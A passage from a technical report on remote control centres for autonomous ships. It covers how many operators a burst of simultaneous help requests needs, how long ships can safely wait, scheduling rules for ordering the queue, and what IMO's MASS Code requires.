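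Arholm found no statistically significant difference in reaction times, which averaged 37 seconds with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six. This is weak evidence that people respond as quickly with six ships as with one, because each group had only four or five members and their times varied widely. The simulated incidents also came one at a time, in separate half-hour sessions.

#### Four cars at the same moment

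The best recent experiment on truly simultaneous requests used cars. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, asked 23 people to guide one to four simulated driverless cars through roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had 120 seconds to resolve them. Participants could see up to two cars at once but control only one. They guided the cars in three ways: choosing a path the system suggested, placing a series of points for the car to follow, and drawing the route with the mouse.

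As the number of cars increased, more requests went unresolved and cars waited longer for instructions. Reported workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The researchers conclude that one person can handle several requests at once, but less well. Their software could present seven at once, but they stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four was already very demanding.

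Some of that decline would have happened even if operators had not slowed down. One person helping four cars in a fixed 120 seconds will leave cars waiting and may run out of time, as the formula for the longest wait predicts. A better sign of strain is how far the cars strayed from the centre of their lane. This distance, averaged across the cars at each point along the route, was about 25% greater with four requests than with one, which suggests that the guidance became worse as well as slower.

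The method of control made a large difference. At the default zoom, a participant needed at least three inputs to get one car through by choosing suggested paths, seven by placing points and ten by drawing. Drawing left the most requests unresolved, and its disadvantage grew sharply with four cars. An interface that seems only slightly slow for one ship could therefore be a serious handicap when several ships request help at once.

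The comparison with ships is limited because the participants were 18 to 28 years old, had no experience of remote control, and used a simulated connection with no delay. Each trial also lasted only two minutes, whereas five operators would need 80 minutes to clear the burst in the example. Professional navigators would probably do better at first, but they would have much more time to tire.

### How far to trust these tests

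On an optimistic reading, trained people already manage several ships reasonably well, and better tools will help them manage more. MUNIN's participants found sensible ways to set priorities when two ships were in trouble. Decision support improved performance in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, suggested paths greatly reduced the work. Operators could also use gaps in their work. If a ship needs ten minutes to carry out a turn, the operator who ordered it might open another request in the meantime, which the formula for the longest wait does not allow for. An operator who is steering a ship directly has no such gaps.

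Arguably, none of the ship experiments tested a surge. In their worst case, two of an operator's six ships had alerts, and the only study with four simultaneous requests used two-minute tasks with cars. None of these studies measured how long an operator spends on the third or fourth ship after an hour of continuous work. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

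The optimistic reading is fair for ordinary days, but the sceptical one is more convincing for a surge. The experiments suggest that operators work harder and perform worse as demands increase, and the loads tested were well below the one in the example. The strongest counterargument is that requests with a shared cause may become quicker to solve, but nobody appears to have tested this with ships. It would also apply only if the ships had the same problem, which a shared cause does not guarantee. If ten ships lose satellite positioning in one anchorage, each still has different vessels around it to avoid.

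Until someone measures how pressure affects handling times, a planner should calculate waits for a range of them. In the example with five operators, the longest wait is 45 minutes if each request takes 15 minutes and 90 minutes if each takes 30. At the original 20 minutes per request, the longest wait would be 80 minutes with four operators and 40 minutes with seven. The uncertainty about how people perform under pressure therefore matters about as much as the choice between four operators and seven.

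Certification tests could supply the missing measurements. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators prove their competence in simulators, in scenarios that include supervising several vessels, poor sensor data, delayed communications and emergency handovers. For such a test to cover a surge, most of an operator's ships would have to request help at the same time, and the examiners would have to time every request.

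## How long a ship can safely wait

In the 30-ship example, 18 ships request help at the same time, and five operators take an hour to get to the last three. That wait is acceptable for a ship that can stay safe without help for several hours, but too long if the ship will run onto a shoal in 40 minutes. The number of operators a burst requires therefore depends on each ship's holding time, which is how long it will reliably stay safe without human help after requesting it.

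The word "reliably" makes holding time a guaranteed minimum. If a ship can usually wait safely for two hours but sometimes for only 30 minutes, and nobody can tell in advance which, its holding time is 30 minutes.

Suppose the coastal container ship in fog sends its request 15 minutes before it would reach the fishing boats. If nobody has helped after ten minutes, it stops its engine and drifts, which is its fallback state. The wind pushes it towards a shoal, and after 50 minutes adrift it would be too close to get clear. Its holding time is therefore 60 minutes, ten under way and 50 adrift. Its batteries might keep the radar and radio running for 12 hours, but that does not lengthen the holding time, because the ship would be too close to the shoal long before they ran out.

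The takeover time depends mainly on the operator and begins only when someone opens the request. If the holding time is 60 minutes and the takeover time is five, someone must open the request within 55 minutes. An operator who opens it after 58 minutes has responded within the holding time but cannot act effectively before that time runs out.

### Asking before the limit

Norwegian researchers have worked out the single-ship version of this problem under the name constrained autonomy. The idea is that a ship may sail unattended only where its automation can foresee its own limits early enough to call someone. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, write the condition as:

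**TDL > TMR**

The maximum response time (TMR) is how long the operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. The minimum deadline (TDL) is the shortest time for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The operator can do something else when TDL is longer than TMR, but otherwise someone has to keep watching.

With an ordinary autopilot, for example, an officer has to watch continuously in waters with obstacles, because the autopilot will hold its course into whatever is ahead. If a collision-warning radar can alert the officer early enough to act, the same autopilot can sail the ship alone until the alert.

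The wording has changed in ways that matter for a fleet. Rødseth's version in *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Rødseth, 2018) compares how long a situation can safely continue without the operator (L) with the longest time the operator may take to respond (TOCL). L is the closest of these quantities to holding time. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020), the deadline is when the ship has to start its fallback response, so if the operator misses it, the container ship stops rather than hitting something. That ship's TDL is ten minutes and its holding time is 60 minutes.

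Fjørtoft and Rødseth also start the response time at the alert, so it would include any time the request spends in a queue. The 2023 definition covers only the time the operator needs. The two times are equal if an operator is free, but in the 18-ship burst they differ by up to an hour. A designer who uses the 2023 definition could satisfy the condition for each ship separately and still have most of the fleet miss their deadlines.

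To find the deadline, Fjørtoft and Rødseth divide a voyage into states defined by measurable conditions such as visibility and how close another ship will pass. The designer estimates the minimum time the ship will spend in each state, then adds up the times along every path that ends in a fallback state. The shortest total is the deadline. For example, if a developing encounter would take at least ten minutes to force the ship to stop, but a sudden fog bank could do so in three minutes, the deadline is three minutes.

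This method doesn't work when nobody knows whether the automation will find a solution. The designer must either set a time limit after which the ship alerts the operator, or have the operator supervise from the start. Rødseth admitted in 2018 that it was not yet clear how easy such limits would be to identify. They are particularly hard to define for software that has learned to recognise objects from examples, because its designers don't know beforehand what it will fail to recognise. The method also assumes that the ship can detect when it is approaching a limit, which it may not do if its position data is false but plausible.

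How far ahead automation can look depends on the conditions. Rødseth and Wennersberg consider a ship whose crew sleeps at night with no backup ashore, and think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close ten nautical miles in 20 minutes, so the radar would have to detect the other ship from further away than that, which is plausible for a large ship but much less so for a small fishing boat. If the request waited 20 minutes in a queue, even this deadline would leave the operator no time to take over.

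### How long a takeover takes

Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that a remote operator could take over safely in less than a minute. They call this an opinion, based partly on driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, and they assume a centre staffed like MUNIN's. Fjørtoft and Rødseth had earlier given indicative figures of up to two minutes for an operator called away from other work and up to ten for someone who might be asleep.

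The experimental evidence is limited. Christensen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 seconds for inland vessels. This is useful as a minimum, but a planner needs a figure closer to the maximum for an operator who has just been dealing with another ship in realistic traffic.

Experience on crewed ships suggests that a safe wait is measured in minutes. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. To the master, the ship has been running itself and suddenly needs help. The masters estimated that getting to the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to make decisions took them an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine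 call.

These times include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a desk doesn't have to make. But a master also has a colleague on the bridge who can explain what has happened. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective and only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. The operator of a crewless ship would have only the alarms and messages at first. The survey is small and relies on memory, so it gives a rough idea of the time scale but can't be used to set a design limit.

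In their most stressful cases, the masters took 3.1 minutes to respond and had 8.1 minutes available on average, which is in effect the holding time. That margin is comfortable for someone who starts at once. In the 30-ship example, however, the 8.1 minutes would pass while the operator was still handling another ship's 20-minute request.

Porathe asks whether a handover should allow "six seconds or six minutes", and expects that an operator who has been busy with another vessel will need minutes. He proposes a display that opens with the alert and shows only what the operator needs first: the type of problem, the weather, the automation's analysis and the manoeuvre it intends to make. A shrinking pie chart counts down to when the ship will carry out that manoeuvre by itself. The operator can approve it or choose another with a click. This should shorten takeovers when the automation has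 understood the problem correctly, though Porathe accepts that it will sometimes get the problem wrong.

He also proposes "operator readiness levels", which would indicate to the ship how quickly its operator is likely to respond, so that it can adjust its behaviour. A centre could extend this to a surge by sending every ship the current waiting time. If the wait were 45 minutes, a ship with an hour of open water ahead could slow down immediately instead of continuing at full speed towards a point where it would need an operator.

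Five minutes is a reasonable planning figure for takeover time on this evidence. It is longer than the researchers' estimates for remote operators and the average time masters gave for an emergency, but shorter than the longest times masters gave. It may be too short for a ship with false position data.

### From one ship to a fleet

For a fleet, the response has to include the time a request spends waiting:

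**Holding time ≥ wait in the queue + takeover time**

If each of the 18 requests takes 20 minutes to handle, including a five-minute takeover, five operators need four rounds to handle them all. Ships in the first round get effective help after five minutes, those in the second after 25, those in the third after 45 and those in the fourth after 65.

If every ship has a holding time of 60 minutes, only the first three rounds are early enough, so the centre needs 18 ÷ 3 = 6 operators to help all 18 ships. With 30 minutes, only two rounds are early enough, and it needs 18 ÷ 2 = 9. With ten minutes, there is time for only one round, so it needs 18 operators, one for each ship.

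In general, for holding time H, takeover time t, handling time s and k requests:

**Rounds in time = ⌊(H − t) / s⌋ + 1**

**Operators needed = ⌈k / rounds in time⌉**

The first pair of half-brackets means "round down" and the second means "round up". If H is shorter than t, no number of operators is enough.

| Holding time of each ship | Rounds in time | Operators needed | Last ship gets effective help after | Ships helped too late by five operators |
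|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 6 | 3 | 105 minutes | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 6 | 45 minutes | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 9 | 25 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 18 | 5 minutes | 13 |

Help comes "too late" if it arrives after the period in which the ship is guaranteed to be safe. Some ships helped too late would probably come to no harm, but the centre could not rely on that.

A little extra holding time can greatly reduce the number of operators needed. With 24 minutes the centre needs 18 operators, but with 25 it needs nine, because each operator then has just enough time to take a second request. Going from 60 minutes to 65 saves only one operator. These thresholds are approximate, since real requests vary in length and some operators will already be busy, but extra minutes generally save the most staff when holding time is very short.

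Handling time affects the number of operators needed more than takeover time does. If each request takes 30 minutes instead of 20, a 60-minute holding time requires nine operators, and a 30-minute one requires 18. If the takeover takes ten minutes instead of five but the whole request still takes 20, the number of operators stays the same in every row of the table. But each ship gets effective help five minutes later, which leaves no margin for ships with holding times of 30 or ten minutes. A display that speeds up takeovers is therefore most useful when ships can wait only a few minutes. When the queue is long, shortening the whole request helps more.

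Designers could also have ships request help earlier. This works for predictable events, such as reaching the edge of an approved area. It works less well for traffic, because many encounters that look awkward half an hour ahead resolve when the other vessel turns. Reporting them all would give operators more time for each request but many more requests. Making the ship able to wait safely for longer gives operators more time without adding requests.

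### Ways of waiting

A ship that can still navigate may be safest if it continues on its route while it waits. For example, a ship that has lost a backup pump in mid-ocean would gain nothing by stopping. To continue safely, the ship needs a route that stays clear for as long as it may have to wait, and sensors that can confirm this. Continuing suits a machinery problem much better than an encounter with an object the ship cannot identify.

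Slowing from 12 knots to six doubles the time a ship takes to reach a fixed hazard such as a shoal. It helps less with an oncoming ship. If both ships are doing 12 knots, slowing one to six reduces their closing speed from 24 knots to 18, which gives only a third more time. A ship also needs some speed for its rudder to work, and a slow ship in a busy lane is a problem for those behind it.

Loitering means sailing slowly back and forth, or in wide turns, inside a clear area. The ship can still steer out of the way, but it needs sea room, working engines and automation that can still avoid traffic. Other crews may find its movements hard to interpret. The IMO gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so other vessels are not required to make way for a loitering ship just because it is waiting for an operator.

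Some vessels can hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters, a technique called dynamic positioning. This takes little space, but it depends on continuous power, enough thrust to resist the wind and current, and accurate position data. An ordinary cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder generally cannot do this, but it can stop and drift, which needs no propulsion. Its holding time is the distance to the nearest danger divided by the drift speed, less a margin for getting clear. A ship drifting at two knots has up to six hours if shallow water is 12 nautical miles away, and up to half an hour if it is one nautical mile away.

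Anchoring can provide the longest wait close to the coast, because the ship needs no engine to stay in place. The anchorage must have suitable depth, a seabed that grips the anchor, room for the ship to swing, and no cables or pipelines below. Travelling there uses up part of the holding time. A person or system must also check that the anchor is holding. A dragging anchor was one of the less frequent reasons for calling the master in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues.

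During the first minutes of a wait, automation could use images of the ship's surroundings to choose a safer manoeuvre. Christensen and colleagues built a system in which an AI model interprets images and either chooses a short, cautious route from a set confined to navigable water or keeps the vessel in place. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the slower models' ability to interpret the scenes, and the chosen routes kept the vessel further from fires than rules based on geometry alone. In a test on the water, the system raised an alert, carried out the manoeuvre and handed over to an operator. It could make takeovers safer, but it was designed to cover the short gap before an operator takes control, and a queue can last an hour.

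### When the event removes the refuge

All of these methods are less reliable when a centre needs them than in calm conditions, because the event that makes many ships request help can also take away the place or equipment that would have kept them safe. Their holding times then shorten together, when the queue is longest.

Storms most clearly limit how long a ship can safely wait. Porathe uses an interim investigation report and other accounts to reconstruct what probably happened to the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway on 23 March 2019. The ship had 1,373 people aboard and was in winds of about 50 knots when it lost all four diesel generators and, as a result, its propulsion. Low lubricating oil had apparently triggered automatic shutdowns meant to protect the engines. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting towards the coast. Engineers restarted the first generator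 after about half an hour, when the ship was roughly ten minutes and one ship's length from grounding.

The *Viking Sky* had about 40 minutes after the blackout, with its anchors down and engineers aboard. The last ships in the five-operator example would have waited 60 minutes for anyone to open their requests. Porathe concludes that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown until the ship reached sheltered water. During a surge, there may be nobody free to postpone a crewless ship's shutdown, so designers also need to decide what the machinery should do if nobody answers.

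Satellite interference removes different options. It degrades dynamic positioning that relies on satellite signals, and anchor alarms that use them to check whether the ship has moved. A ship close to land could instead use radar to measure its distance from fixed points. Drifting in open water needs no precise position, so interference there may hardly reduce the holding time.

A single ship in a strait might safely stop at the edge of the traffic, but several would obstruct one another and everyone else. Anchorages can fill up too. If ten ships all plan to fall back on an anchorage with room for four, six will have no place there when all ten need it at once. A centre would have to count the places available as well as the ships, and allow for other companies' ships heading for the same shelter.

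A shared software fault could be the worst case or one of the mildest. If the faulty program also controls the fallback response, the holding time could be close to zero across the fleet. But a ship in open water and good weather may be able to wait for hours if a separate, simpler system can stop it.

The objection rules out a single holding time for all conditions, but it doesn't make holding useless. Each cause prevents some ways of waiting but not others. Jamming doesn't stop a ship from drifting in open water, and a storm forecast usually gives ships time to reach shelter or keep well away from the coast. Planners should avoid combining a holding time measured in calm weather with a burst measured in a storm. In the example, if a gale reduces the holding time from 60 minutes to 30, the centre needs nine operators instead of six, and five operators would help eight ships too late instead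 of three.

### What an owner could honestly guarantee

A guarantee of several hours seems realistic for a ship that can drift or continue slowly on the open ocean, in moderate weather and many miles from the nearest danger. It would still need to keep clear of other vessels, or at least make itself visible and warn them. Near a coast, an hour or more may be realistic if the ship has room to drift or can reach an anchorage, and the wind stays below a stated limit. In a busy traffic lane, the guarantee may be a few minutes or nothing, so a ship should enter one only if an operator is already assigned to it for the passage.

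A useful guarantee would state the method, the place and the conditions, for example "60 minutes adrift, at least five nautical miles from shallow water, in winds below 30 knots, without satellite positioning." The numbers are illustrative, but someone could test a guarantee like this, and a centre could use it in the queue calculation. The stated conditions also show when the guarantee lapses. If the wind rises to 40 knots, the centre must assume a shorter time or assign an operator.

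During the voyage, a ship could recalculate how long it can safely wait and send that figure with each request. The figure would differ from Porathe's countdown, which runs until the automation makes its own manoeuvre. An operator with several requests also needs to know how long each ship will stay safe after that manoeuvre.

Any figure for how long a ship can safely wait would have to change with the route. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, note that guidelines for approving autonomous ships concentrate on specific operations in a specific area, so moving a ship may require a costly new approval. They look for a way of approving ships that is less tied to geography. Safe waiting time would probably still depend partly on geography, because it depends on the distance to the nearest shoal as well as on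 the ship's own drift speed and battery life.

### What the rules require

The MASS Code sets many requirements for fallback states but no minimum duration. IMO defines the fallback response as the actions needed to enter a fallback state, stay in it safely and eventually recover from it. Designers should define these actions in advance, make them testable, and show that the fallback state prevents the ship's condition from getting worse and does not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time in normal operation. If the ship goes beyond a predefined fallback state, its contingency plans should begin.

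Of the Code's provisions, the requirement for independent alternatives best addresses the loss of a refuge. Section 7.9 supports it by calling for designers to consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, and to provide independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. A storm that disables both the engine and the anchor is one such event. But the section covers multiple systems on one ship and doesn't address several ships needing the same anchorage or operator.

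IMO also says that if a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review. Those assumptions should include how long a request will wait, since each added ship can make the others wait longer.

Under Section 8.7.4, operators should have "ample time" to take over, but the section gives no figure. That is defensible, because the time needed would differ between mid-ocean and a strait, and a fixed minimum could encourage designers to aim for it everywhere. But an owner could meet the wording with a takeover time measured on one ship with a free operator, without considering how long a ship might wait when every operator is busy.

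The Code comes closest to setting a duration in its rules on security and power. If a ship loses communication after a security incident, it should be able to maintain a fallback state until secure communication and control return. Its electrical system should be able to sustain fallback states, and should keep essential systems running in an emergency for the periods set by SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. Those periods apply to the power supply, and a ship that still has electricity could drift ashore within the first hour.

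Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check them, have described their requirements in similarly open terms. According to Lee and Rødseth, a 2018 guideline from one society, DNV GL (now DNV), distinguishes two levels of fallback. The first may last only a limited time. The second is a last resort, such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion, and must last until outside help can reach the ship. Offshore Energy reports that DNV has since introduced a set of class notations called AROS, which build on that guideline and take what DNV calls a "deliberately flexible" approach. Neither account gives a minimum number of minutes, though the detailed rules for a particular ship may contain one.

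The record attached to IMO's model certificate includes a table of the ship's fallback states, with columns for the conditions that trigger each state and the predefined response. A third column could give the minimum time the ship can safely stay in each state, and the weather, location and equipment that this time depends on.

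## Deciding which ship is helped first

If 18 ships with 60-minute holding times request help at once, five operators get to three of them too late, and the order of the queue determines which three. Holding times usually differ between ships, so the order can also change how many get help too late.

Suppose one operator receives requests from ships A, B and C, in that order. A can wait 90 minutes for someone to open its request, B can wait 10, and C can wait 35. These limits already include time for the takeover, and each request takes 20 minutes to handle.

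| Ship | Can wait | Request opened, first come, first served | Request opened, earliest deadline first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 minutes | At once | After 40 minutes |
| B | 10 minutes | After 20 minutes (too late) | At once |
| C | 35 minutes | After 40 minutes (too late) | After 20 minutes |

Under earliest deadline first, the operator starts with the ship that has the least time left and reaches all three ships in time. First come, first served takes the same hour of work, but the operator reaches only ship A in time.

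### What a centre needs to know about each ship

Ranking A, B and C by time left gave a good order because each request took equally long and one operator could reach all three ships. In a larger surge, the centre also needs to know how long each request will take, how bad the outcome would be if nobody acted, and whether someone ashore could change it.

The effect of a late answer depends on what the ship will do by itself. If it will drop anchor in sheltered water, a late answer causes some delay, but if it will drift across a ferry route, people could die. Porathe's alert display would show part of this at a glance, because an orange border marks a warning that needs no manual action.

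Severity alone is a poor guide to which ship to help first. A ship with a dead engine and a dragging anchor may be in the most danger, but a remote operator can do little beyond calling a tug and warning nearby vessels. Those calls take a few minutes and should come early, but the operator should not then spend an hour on that ship while one that can still steer is waiting.

Other ships may not need an operator. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) uses software to advise an operator which robot to assist, when the robots can also finish their tasks alone. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), each robot decides whether to join the operator's queue or carry on without help. A ship facing a 40-minute queue might similarly do better to anchor immediately, while there is still room.

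A ship should also withdraw its request if the problem goes away, for example because the fishing boats ahead have moved. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this option in a mathematical model of several software agents that share one person's help. An agent can keep looking for an answer after asking, and it withdraws the question if it finds one, which leaves the person free to help the others.

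### Why the shortest time goes first

Earliest deadline first is based on a 1955 result known as Jackson's rule, after J. R. Jackson. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020) present it in *Elements of Scheduling* for one worker with several jobs. Doing the jobs in order of deadline will finish them all on time if any order can. If none can, deadline order still keeps the longest delay as short as possible.

The proof works by swapping neighbouring jobs. Suppose a plan puts a job with a later deadline immediately before one with an earlier deadline. Swapping them makes the job with the earlier deadline finish sooner. The other job now finishes when its neighbour used to, but its deadline is later, so it overruns by no more than its neighbour did. Repeating these swaps puts all the jobs in deadline order without making the worst overrun longer.

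Jackson's deadlines are for finishing a job, whereas a ship needs an operator to start in time. This makes no difference if all requests take equally long. Otherwise, the centre should rank ships by the time left plus the handling time. Suppose one ship can wait 25 minutes and needs 40 minutes of help, while another can wait 30 minutes and needs ten. Ranking by time left alone puts the 40-minute request first, and the operator starts helping the other ship ten minutes too late. Adding handling time gives totals of 65 and 40 minutes, so the shorter request goes first and both ships get help in time.

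Requests that arrive one after another are also hard to order, because if A's request arrives a minute before B's, the operator will already have started on A. Lenstra and Shmoys show that deadline order is still the best rule if the worker can interrupt one job for another, and that it requires no knowledge of future arrivals. Without interruptions, finding the best order becomes a very hard computing problem. An operator who is steering A through traffic cannot put it aside for B, but one who is still reading A's data can, although this will require a second takeover later.

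The guarantee is for one operator. It also holds for several operators if all requests arrive together and take equally long to handle, as in the 18-ship burst, but not if handling times vary.

### When there isn't time for every ship

Suppose one operator receives four requests within a few seconds. The last column is a score for the harm if help comes too late. Ship E could collide with a ferry, while the others would run gently onto sand.

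| Ship | Can wait | Handling time | Harm if too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 |
| E | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 |
| F | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 |
| G | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 |

An operator working in deadline order helps D at once and opens E's request after 20 minutes, which is five minutes too late. E then takes 40 minutes, so F and G also get help too late. Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini (1995), in *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*, call this a domino effect, in which one missed deadline can cause all the following ones to be missed. Deadline order is prone to this because it puts the ship closest to its deadline first, even if that ship can no longer be helped in time.

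The Moore-Hodgson method orders jobs so that as few as possible are late. Moore published it in 1968 and credited this version to T. J. Hodgson (Potts and Strusevich, *Fifty Years of Scheduling*). The planner adds jobs one at a time in deadline order. Whenever the job just added would be late, the planner removes the longest job chosen so far and leaves it until the end. Here D fits, but E would be late, and E is the longest request so far, so the planner removes it. F and G then fit, and only E gets help too late.

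This result is the best by number of ships but terrible for the ferry. A rule that minimises total harm would help E first and then F, but help would reach D and G too late.

| Rule | Order | Helped in time | Ships too late | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | D, E, F, G | D | 3 | 12 |
| Fewest ships late (Moore-Hodgson) | D, F, G, E | D, F, G | 1 | 10 |
| Least total harm | E, F, D, G | E, F | 2 | 2 |

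Minimising harm is the most defensible aim, but it requires a score for each kind of accident, which means deciding how many groundings are as bad as one collision. The company should set these scores before a surge, and the regulator should be able to check them, since an owner might be tempted to give its own cargo too much weight. With one operator and 18 ships, there are 262,144 possible sets of ships to help in time, which a computer can check quickly.

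A centre could also use deadline order on ordinary days and change its method only when time runs short. Buttazzo and colleagues simulated a computer with 100 tasks, comparing four ways to rank them and three ways to deal with overload. Plain deadline order did best when there was time for every task, but its performance fell sharply under overload. The most effective method in most conditions kept deadline order but checked for overload whenever a task arrived. If there was one, the method set aside the least valuable task whose removal would end the overload, and it tried to bring tasks back when others finished early. If the four ships' requests arrive in alphabetical order, this method sets D aside when E's request arrives, and later sets aside F or G. This leaves the operator with E and one other ship, as under the least-harm rule.

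The simulation differs from a remote operations centre in two important ways. A computer loses little by stopping halfway through a task, and tasks finished late earn no credit in the study. A ship past its holding time may still be worth helping, so the centre should keep it in the queue and reassess what help could achieve.

Some waiting ships are losing money but are in no danger. For these, Potts and Strusevich describe Smith's rule, published in 1956, which minimises the total cost of waiting. The operator divides each ship's cost per minute of delay by its handling time, then helps the ships in order from the highest result to the lowest. A ship with a low cost of delay can therefore go first if its problem takes only two minutes to resolve.

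### Why a ship cannot calculate its own place in the queue

The centre cannot always get the right order by sorting urgency scores based on each ship's own condition. When E is absent, D should go before F, because that order lets the operator reach D, F and G in time. When E is also waiting, F should go before D, even though neither ship's condition, and therefore neither score, has changed.

Wang and colleagues similarly prove that, for their software agents, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person who answers. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model has no hard deadlines and every answer takes the same time,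 so these percentages can't be applied to ships. The practical lesson that does carry over is that ships should send the facts behind their urgency and the centre should work out the order.

### Requests with the same cause

Eighteen requests may raise far fewer than 18 separate questions. If jamming causes 12 ships to send requests about whether to rely on radar for their position, one operator can investigate and answer all of them. Neurohr and colleagues include a "strategic control" mode for this kind of work, in which the operator gives instructions to the entire fleet.

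Suppose the shared answer takes one of the five operators 30 minutes, since it needs more care than a single case. The other four operators handle the six remaining requests in two rounds, so none of those ships waits more than 20 minutes. All 18 ships then have an answer or an operator within 30 minutes, whereas three would have waited an hour if operators had handled every request separately. Any ship in the group that can't wait 30 minutes should get individual help instead.

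Paragraph 13.4.4 of the MASS Code classes a problem shared by several ships as an alarm, which is sensible because 12 minor questions arriving together are a sign of serious trouble. But the rule doesn't help an operator choose among the 12 ships. If software turned each question into a separate alarm, a ship about to run aground could be hard to spot. The Code's preference for one alert per situation should help, and IMO also asks designers to keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. A centre could satisfy all three provisions by showing one alarm for the shared cause and listing the affected ships below it in order of time left.

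A mistake in a fleet-wide instruction reaches every ship. Suppose operators give a wrong answer one time in 100, and that their mistakes are independent. If 12 ships get separate answers, there is an 11% chance that at least one answer is wrong, but rarely more than one or two are. A single shared answer is wrong only 1% of the time, but then all 12 ships act on it. The average number of misdirected ships is 0.12 in both cases. Grouping therefore makes errors rarer but much larger, and one mistake can leave a centre that is already short of operators with 12 ships in trouble.

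A supervisor can reduce this risk by sending the instruction first to one ship with plenty of sea room and watching the result for a few minutes. A second person should check the instruction if anyone is free. Each ship should also check it against its own surroundings and report back if it can't comply safely, because an instruction to slow to six knots may be right for 11 ships but dangerous for a twelfth with a tanker close behind it.

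Instructions to slow down or hold position work better than new routes for a whole fleet because they are easier to reverse and because each ship's master must approve any change to its voyage plan. The centre must also leave out any ship that an operator is already steering, since IMO does not allow control from two places at once.

### Ships that block one another

Robotaxis have blocked other robotaxis in San Francisco, and autonomous ships could do the same in a narrow channel. Suppose ship H has stopped at the channel entrance, where it can safely wait two hours. Ship J is stuck behind it and can wait 40 minutes. Ship K is elsewhere and can wait 25 minutes. Each request takes 20 minutes to handle.

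Ranking by time left gives the order K, J, H. The operator helps K, then opens J's request and finds that J cannot move until H does. Even if the operator switches to H immediately, H clears at minute 40 at the earliest, and any time spent discovering the problem makes J late.

Lenstra and Shmoys correct for jobs that must be done in sequence by passing the blocked job's deadline back to the job before it. J can wait 40 minutes, so H must be clear by then, and an operator must open H's request within 20 minutes. The operator therefore opens the requests in the order H, K, J, after 0, 20 and 40 minutes. All three ships get help in time, and the operator wastes no time on a ship that is still blocked.

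The software works backwards from the last ship when the line is longer. It needs a map of which ships block which, and the positions on that map have to be correct. The method also fails if two ships are each waiting for the other to move. One operator should then handle both as a single case, since two operators working separately might order them into the same gap.

### Who sets the order

Software can rank 18 requests almost instantly and rank them again whenever something changes. A supervisor who spent one minute on each request would need 18 minutes, which is longer than B's ten-minute limit. But the supervisor may know that a tug is already on its way to one ship, or that the pilot service has just closed the channel another was heading for.

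The software's order should probably take effect at once, but the supervisor should be able to change it. If the supervisor does, the display should show which other ships would get help too late as a result. Operators should not choose which ship to help, because someone absorbed in one ship's problem is poorly placed to judge the rest. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) divides the work similarly for road vehicles, between a fleet manager and remote operators who each deal with one vehicle at a time.

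IMO leaves the final decision to people. Under paragraph 18.2.6, the software should "assist with the prioritization" of emergency and other situations on board, and under paragraph 13.2.2, there should be a way to assess urgency when several alerts need handling. The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. This works well for one ship, but two masters could each reasonably insist on the next free operator. The company should decide in advance who settles such a dispute, and the supervisor is the obvious choice.

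The supervisor can apply the chosen order across the whole centre by moving ships between workstations, as paragraph 13.4.2 provides. If each operator ranks only the ships at their own workstation, a ship with 50 minutes left at a quiet workstation may get help before a ship with ten minutes left at a busy one.

Designs that rank ships have had little testing. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, presents a prototype with a screen for each of five ferries and a single queue of cases that may need a person. The queue has four levels: "Info" for events the operator should know about, "Caution" for events to watch, "Warning" for events that need a decision within a time window, and "Critical" for events that need immediate action. Routine dockings and departures stay out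 of the queue.

Yang bases priority on severity, time pressure, the effect on the ferry service, and whether the operator can help. These criteria are close to what a triage queue needs, but during a surge the effect on service should only break ties, because a ship in danger should never wait behind a delayed crossing.

Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype by talking through scenarios. They understood its general logic but found the time predictions hard to interpret and noticed that information on the two main screens did not always match. Both faults would be serious in a surge, when the order of help depends on the time left and operators have no time to check which screen is right. Yang proposes countdowns, clearer statements of impact and consistent labels across the screens. The review did not test whether operators using the display would help ships in a better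 order, and Yang leaves simulator tests to future work.

### When all the estimates are wrong together

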